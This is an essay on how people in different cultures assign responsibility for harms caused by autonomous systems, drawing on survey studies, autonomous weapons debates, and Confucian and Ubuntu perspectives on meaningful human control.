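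The respondents also said whether the new manager should apologise, be punished with a fine or loss of pay, or improve safety training and monitoring. The more responsible they held the manager, the more they favoured punishment (a partial correlation of 0.43) and an apology (0.42). Their views on improving safety had almost no connection with responsibility (0.05), so they were not just giving the manager the job of preventing the next accident. They connected the apology with blame, although the correlations do not show how many wanted an apology.

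No Americans took part in this survey, so it cannot show whether Japanese people and Americans expect different people to apologize. Zemba and colleagues suggest that the Japanese public would take a leader's apology as the company accepting its responsibility, while Americans would take it as a sign that the leader personally caused the harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, a faultless person who follows Kiener's advice to come forward and answer for a harm may look guilty in the United States.

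### A war crime by a machine

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the versions and an AI system that makes its own decisions in the other half. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

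In all three countries, people held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. The combined responsibility of pilot and general stayed about the same. People seem to have moved some responsibility to the general but left much of it with the machine. On average, they rated the AI's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea of holding a machine responsible.

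The difference between the human and AI pilots was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Japan fell between the two Western countries, and the variation among the three was not statistically significant. But one result resembles the school study's, in that Japanese participants clearly held the general responsible even when he had sent a human pilot, whereas Americans and Germans did not.

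Country had a small effect overall. Kneer and Christen measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. By this measure, the type of pilot explained 16 per cent of the variation in judgments of the pilot's responsibility, and country explained 5 per cent. Most of the variation was among people from the same country who had read the same version.

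Kneer and Christen cite similar results from a 2021 study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in which people in the United States and Japan blamed robots in moral dilemmas in much the same way. Kneer and Christen also warn that the three countries they studied are all educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, so larger differences may exist elsewhere. They asked participants about causal and moral responsibility, but not about who had control or who should answer to the families.

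### What experts in the Asia-Pacific expect

*An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021) covers a wider range of countries. It reports a survey of 48 scholars and policymakers, mostly in the Asia-Pacific. Respondents ranked who should bear responsibility in a scenario where an autonomous system, working within the manufacturer's specifications, attacks a civilian vehicle because of an error.

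Overall, about 57 per cent of respondents put the manufacturer in the top three, 56 per cent the designers and 47 per cent the commander who ordered the system into use. The countries seemed to differ. Australians tended to rank the manufacturer and designers high, and none put the commander first. About two-thirds of Indonesians and Singaporeans put the commander in the top three. Three-quarters of Singaporeans and two-thirds of Indonesians also included politicians in the top three, compared with 30 per cent of Australians and 44 per cent of Americans.

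These contrasts are based on very few people. The survey had 10 respondents each from Australia and the United States, and 20 from all the South-East Asian countries combined. Judging from the percentages, only about 34 people seem to have answered this question, so "three-quarters of Singaporeans" could mean three people out of four. Respondents may also have understood "responsibility" in different senses.

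The paper cites a much larger 2019 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which opponents of autonomous weapons gave their reasons. In Australia, 65 per cent of them said the weapons would be unaccountable, but only 36 per cent did in the United States. A simple contrast between East and West would miss this difference between two Western countries.

### Passengers who cannot steer

Studies of driverless cars have measured perceived control more directly. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, including participants from China and South Korea. The experiments compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, and in each case it injured a pedestrian in the same way.

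Participants held the owner or passenger of a driverless vehicle more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. They did so because they expected someone using a driverless car to foresee what might happen, not because they thought that person had more control over the driving. The result held for both nationalities, and even when the owner or passenger was not in the vehicle.

Perceived control does affect how responsible people hold someone when the amount of control varies. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, *Human and machine drivers* (2023), 1,657 people in China and South Korea judged crashes modelled on the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. The human in the car was a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger. The more the car did by itself, the less responsible participants held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. This was true in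 both countries, whether the crash caused an injury or a death.

Together, these studies suggest that people in China and South Korea use both traditional conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, but sometimes hold someone responsible for an outcome they foresaw even if they did not control it. The studies do not show whether Europeans or Americans would do the same, and agreement between two East Asian neighbours is weak evidence of agreement around the world.

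### Whose lives should a car protect?

The largest cross-cultural study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), concerns whose interests a machine should serve, not who is responsible for it. It reports the results of an online game that collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differ in nine respects, such as age, number, sex, social status and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

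The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than in the other clusters.
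- A Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young and women, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

All three clusters had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for sparing people who obeyed the law. However, players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and players from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger number of people.

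Nearly half a million players also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference, less than 10 percentage points for any of the nine preferences. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare women, but women's preference was stronger. Individuals may still have disagreed with one another, even those of the same age and religion.

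The method has serious weaknesses. Players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, although the moral differences between countries did correlate with differences in other surveys of values. Awad and colleagues also standardised each preference before grouping the countries. This makes the clusters easier to compare, but a large gap on the standardised scale may be small in percentage points.

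The game also makes players pick one group, even if they think a car should ignore age and status. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered equal treatment as an option in a study published in 2020, many people chose it. German guidelines from 2017 prohibit cars from distinguishing between people by age, and the game cannot show how many players would have supported that rule.

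Cultures may agree more about ordinary driving than about unavoidable deaths. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries where in its lane an automated car should drive, which affects how it divides risk among road users. This question is closer to the decisions a car makes every day, such as how much space to give a cyclist. The answers were very similar across countries, and cyclists' answers did not differ significantly from other people's.

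### What a designer can learn from this

These findings can help designers and companies predict whom people will turn to after an accident. A company that operates delivery robots in Japan should probably have a senior manager ready to apologise, even if that manager joined last month. The findings can also show where one rule might lead to different designs. The Asia-Pacific survey paper describes a hypothetical case in which an Australian team and an Indonesian team must both build accountability into a weapon. The Australians might focus on the manufacturer's quality control, and the Indonesians on training commanders. Each team could believe it had followed the rule while neglecting what the other considered essential, so the rule should specify what it requires of both manufacturers and commanders.

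National averages are less useful for deciding how a system should treat a particular person. A Japanese user, for example, may be one of those who would excuse the new principal. If the difference matters to a design, it is better to ask the people who will use the system or be at risk from it.

A survey also cannot establish who was in control. The new principal did not control what happened to the eggs, no matter how many people wanted the principal to take a pay cut. Similarly, if nobody understood the system and was able to act, a company does not meet the tracing condition by appointing someone to apologise. The apology could even hide the problem, because it might satisfy the public while the people who released a badly tested system kept their jobs. Surveys cannot settle the philosophical question of whether the tracing condition relies too heavily on a Western idea of individual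 responsibility.

Widespread agreement can also be mistaken. Players of the Moral Machine somewhat preferred sparing executives over homeless people, and Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow such preferences. People in three countries held an AI pilot morally responsible, but such a system cannot answer to victims' families or suffer punishment.

The passenger in the driverless taxi has a similar complaint. As with car manufacturers, a general expectation that accidents will happen is a weak basis for blame. Unless the passenger knew of a particular danger, it seems unfair to hold them more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Zhai and colleagues conclude that public discussion and the law should manage the social pressure such passengers may face. A taxi company could help by saying publicly, before any accident, that it will take responsibility for how its cars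 drive.

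## Does the account assume one culture's idea of the responsible person?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave some room for cultural differences in their account. They call meaningful human control "context- and norm-dependent", because designers must first decide which moral reasons are relevant in a given setting, whose reasons these are, and how closely the system has to follow them. Liu and Xu describe this as a choice about "whose ethics" should govern an AI system.

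An automated car, for instance, should follow the law and also some unwritten conventions, which vary between countries. A British driver who flashes their headlights at a junction usually means "after you", while an Italian driver more often means "I'm not stopping". A car that had learned only the British convention could pull out at the wrong moment in Rome. This difference is fairly shallow, because both conventions exist to prevent collisions.

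The comparison between a care robot and a shop robot is more fundamental, because it concerns how much a reason counts. A shop robot can go on describing vacuum cleaners to a customer who sighs, but a robot lifting a patient out of bed should stop if the patient sighs.

Both examples concern what the machine must respond to. Cultures may also disagree about what makes a human being responsible for the machine.

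### Roles, law and training

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that law and social practice help make people fair targets for blame. A nurse and a visitor may hear the same alarm from a care robot, but the nurse has the training, the licence and the duty to respond. If both ignore it, we blame the nurse much more, even though either could have pressed the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a suitable system of rules is a necessary part of control. Designers therefore have to work on institutions as well as machines. They should find out whether people are able and motivated to do what their role requires, and create new training and licences if they are not.

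*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, cites the account as an example of equating responsibility with control. It objects that this presupposes someone who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness. The objection is unfair, because on this account a pilot can be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. The paper proposes asking instead whether people can generally recognise the relevant reasons, respond appropriately within their roles, and answer to others over time. This alternative is close to the account the paper criticises.

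The account therefore doesn't treat the responsible person as isolated from others. But the tracing condition still requires at least one individual who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it. This requirement is the part of the account most likely to reflect one culture's view.

### Who is the human in human control?

The international relations scholar John Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) that we can't say what meaningful control is until we have said who counts as a "meaningful human". He reviews research on security, on law and ethics, and on engineering, and finds much the same idea of a person in all three: a rational, self-governing holder of rights, modelled on a white Western man. In security research this person is a calm strategist, and in law an individual who acts consciously and can answer for their actions.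 Engineers value unemotional calculation, which a machine may do better than any human.

Williams thinks this leaves out the people who live where autonomous weapons are most likely to be used. Many of them, in countries such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, have already experienced armed drones. Williams found no interest in what standards they would set, which tasks they would allow a weapon to perform, or how much military advantage they think an army should give up for control. Santoni de Sio co-wrote a survey of people's values about these weapons that left non-Western views for further research. The law holds people accountable for attacks, but the states most likely to use the weapons write and enforce much of that law. Williams calls accountability to the civilians living under these weapons "vicarious at best".

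A design can take account of such people without consulting them. Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control of drones*, imagine an unarmed drone that supports a United Nations peace mission. In one version, the drone scores its options using weights of 5 for the soldiers' safety, 3 for the local population's feelings and 1 for its own return to base. Flying high scores 12 and flying low, which might upset the villagers, scores 5, so the drone flies high. This is good for the villagers, but someone else decided how much their feelings count. Steen and colleagues say the weights should fit the values of both the soldiers' country and the local one, but they don't explain how to find out the local values.

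Williams also thinks the debate ignores traditions in which people exist only through their relationships. He mentions Daoism, Confucianism and Andean cultures in which life forces run between people and other living things. He argues that, on such views, it makes little sense to define "the human" in the abstract and then ask how much control that human needs.

The charge that researchers have not consulted the people at risk is convincing, though researchers could correct this by doing so. The philosophical charge is less convincing against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than against some of the other work Williams reviews, because in Fischer's account a person becomes responsible by learning in childhood how other people react to what he or she does. Williams does not want to replace the existing work. He says little about what control would look like in a relational tradition because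 he thinks this calls for research led by the communities concerned.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body, complicates his picture because it evidently saw no conflict between meaningful human control and African values. In Resolution 473 of 2021, it called for meaningful human control to be "codified as a human rights principle". In the same resolution, it asked states to take African values seriously in governing AI, in order to address "global epistemic injustice", and named Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of community, as one of these values.

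Williams could reply that the Commission had to use the language of international law to be heard. He makes a similar point about non-Western governments at the United Nations, and he criticises Heyns (2017) for using Ubuntu merely to support a legal right to dignity. Heyns argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous force even if machines become better than people at choosing targets. But if agreeing with a Western idea always counts as a sign of exclusion, no evidence could show that an African lawyer just thinks the idea is good. Williams's stronger point is that lawyers and diplomats are not the people who live under the drones.

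### A father, a son and a robot

Comparing how several views treat one case helps show what a different idea of the person would change. In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a busy son buys a robot to look after his elderly father. In a hypothetical variation on the story, the father falls twice in the kitchen, gets up unhurt and tells the robot not to mention it to his son. The robot keeps quiet, and the father breaks his hip in a third fall.

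On the standard account, the relevant reasons include the father's wish for privacy and his need for safety, and designers must decide which prevails. At least one person must understand how the robot handles such secrets and that others may blame them for the result. This could be the son, if the company explained the setting to him, or someone at the company. Control is sufficient if the robot responds reliably to the reasons that matter and that person can change the setting. If the son thought the robot would report every fall, and the company's engineers thought families would check for themselves, there is a responsibility gap.

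**Confucian role ethics.** On this view, people are first of all sons, mothers, teachers and friends, and they become good by living these roles well. The philosopher Henry Rosemont contrasted "role-bearing persons" with the "rights-bearing individuals" of Western theory. A teacher who skips classes and grades unfairly fails as a teacher and, by doing so, as a moral person, in an example of Qin Zhu's from Novum's *Ritualizing Robots* (2021). Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian robot ethics*, propose this role-based approach as an alternative to programming robots with general rules. (This is Tom Williams, not John.)

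In the father's case, the reasons that count come from his relationship with his son. The son has a duty to know how his father is, so the father's request for secrecy doesn't settle the matter. But the father is also owed respect, so perhaps the robot should urge him to tell his son before it reports anything without his knowledge. The robot might also reproach the son, since Zhu has argued on Confucian grounds that a morally competent robot should be able to rebuke people.

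Zhu thinks the robot in the film is acceptable if it helps with the housework, but becomes a problem if it takes over the son's duties to his father. The son can't pass on his responsibility by buying a machine. Confucius complained in the *Analects* that people thought they were good children if they fed their parents, although people feed dogs and horses too. A robot could report every fall and still leave the son doing too little of the care himself.

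This last objection seems to concern good care more than control. If a son understands the robot perfectly but never visits his father, he still controls what the robot does, and he is responsible for neglecting his father. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can agree, because they regard control as necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Still, visiting can also help the son control the robot, because he is more likely to notice a bruise if he visits every week.

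Chengeta's *Dignity, ubuntu, humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* introduces Ubuntu with the saying that "a person is a person through other people", and concludes that letting robots decide who lives or dies is inconsistent with Ubuntu. According to *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ubuntu holds that right actions are those that connect people rather than separate them.

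Many people's reasons therefore count in the father's case, including those of a neighbour who brought him soup until the robot began to cook. His consent to the robot's cameras may not be enough, because the neighbour appears on the recordings too. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) describes a relational criticism of treating consent as one individual's choice, which is that data about one person also affects others.

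According to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), Western frameworks assume that accountability requires understanding, whereas Ubuntu ties it to being part of a community. The paper suggests that communities, as well as individual principals, might oversee AI agents. The family and neighbours would then answer together for leaving the father alone with the robot. They would have enough control if they saw him often and could question what the robot did and have its behaviour changed.

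| | Whose reasons count | Who is responsible | What is enough control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Whoever's are relevant, probably the father's first | At least one individual who understands the robot and their own responsibility | Reliable responses, and someone who understands and can change them |
| Confucian role ethics | Father's and son's, as their roles require | The son, who cannot delegate his duty | The robot assists while the son goes on caring for his father |
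| Ubuntu | Everyone whose relationships the robot affects | Family and community together | People around the father notice problems and can correct the robot |

Shared oversight might well have saved the father's hip, since a neighbour could have seen him limping after the second fall. But if the robot detects falls by sound and misses anyone who slides quietly to the floor, the neighbours won't learn this just by caring about him. In any culture, someone who knows about the flaw has to tell them.

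Cultures may reasonably differ more on who should face the family's anger. Dividing the tracing condition's two requirements between people is dangerous if those who know about a flaw never talk to those who answer for the robot, as with the programmers and the commanders. A community could avoid this without finding one person who meets both requirements, as long as the knowledge reliably reaches people who will act on it.

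Some African proposals combine collective and individual accountability. *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Olumba, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) bases collective human accountability on Ubuntu and uses it to strengthen the case for meaningful human control. *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025) calls for both institutional and individual accountability when military AI violates people's rights, along with redress for the victims. Combining the two seems wise, since purely collective accountability would let a careless engineer escape personal blame.

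### Should each society set its own standard?

Even if ideas of responsibility differ this much, letting local norms decide everything could exclude the reasons of people with less authority. Suppose that custom in the son's village gives him authority over the household, while his wife does most of the caring. The robot reports her movements to him and ignores her when she says that lifting the old man hurts her back. If custom alone decides which reasons are relevant, the robot tracks all the relevant reasons, because her pain does not count as one.

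A defender could say that the robot is under control but the custom is bad, much as the commander's unlawful attack was under control but wrong. However, an account that relies entirely on local norms has no standard for calling the custom bad. It also treats the village as if everyone in it agreed, when the wife, and even half the village, may reject the custom.

Relational traditions have their own critics and reformers. Williams and Zhu (2026) acknowledge the strict patriarchal origins of Confucian role ethics and look for a feminist version. A different worry about Ubuntu is that it could leave an outcast with little protection. In Sabelo Mhlambi's account, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, personhood depends on a continuing commitment to relationships, so a person can lose it and regain it. But on the version in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, human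 beings are inviolable because of their capacity for harmonious relationships, which an outcast still has.

Appealing to local norms also doesn't determine whose norms apply when a system crosses a border. If one country's drone attacks a village in another, both countries have norms, and John Williams objects that only one set counts. His criticism itself depends on the general principle that those who will live with a weapon should have a say in how people control it, and that principle must apply to village elders as well as to the Pentagon.

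Another possibility is to choose the norms by a fair procedure. The son's family could meet and decide together when the robot may keep a secret. This respects disagreement, but the procedure needs rules too. If only the men speak, the wife is no better off, and if everyone has one vote, the household has already given up part of its custom. Steen and colleagues find it hard to decide which people a relational approach should include, and a procedure can't settle this because some people must be included before it can begin.

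That is a good reason to set a few requirements in advance. A plausible minimum would be that someone understands the system's serious limits and can get it changed or stopped, that everyone's death or severe distress counts for something, and that anyone at serious risk can object and get an answer. Societies could then add their own rules, so one might require the son to visit while another might let the father keep his secrets.

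People can accept such a minimum for different reasons. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk in which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz compares utilitarian, Kantian and Ubuntu views. All three support the intuition that it is unjust for the very rich not to help people who are poor through no fault of their own. Under Ubuntu, your long-standing tie to your mother also gives you a reason to save her before a stranger, but a utilitarian would not treat that tie as a basic reason. The theories can therefore agree on a minimum and still differ elsewhere, and a community could still object that a right to complain as an individual fits its customs badly.

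The harder problem is who sets the minimum. Heyns's 2013 report, which brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council, followed expert meetings in Pretoria as well as Florence, so the early debate wasn't confined to the West. But Chengeta describes the experts as roboticists, military specialists, philosophers and international lawyers. Every party to the weapons convention now has a say, but because the convention works by consensus, a powerful state can block protection for people who live elsewhere. Including more governments would help only partly, since a government may not speak for the people it puts at risk. The convention's experts have two more years of work ahead, enough time to ask people in Somalia or Yemen what an operator should have to know before releasing a weapon above them.
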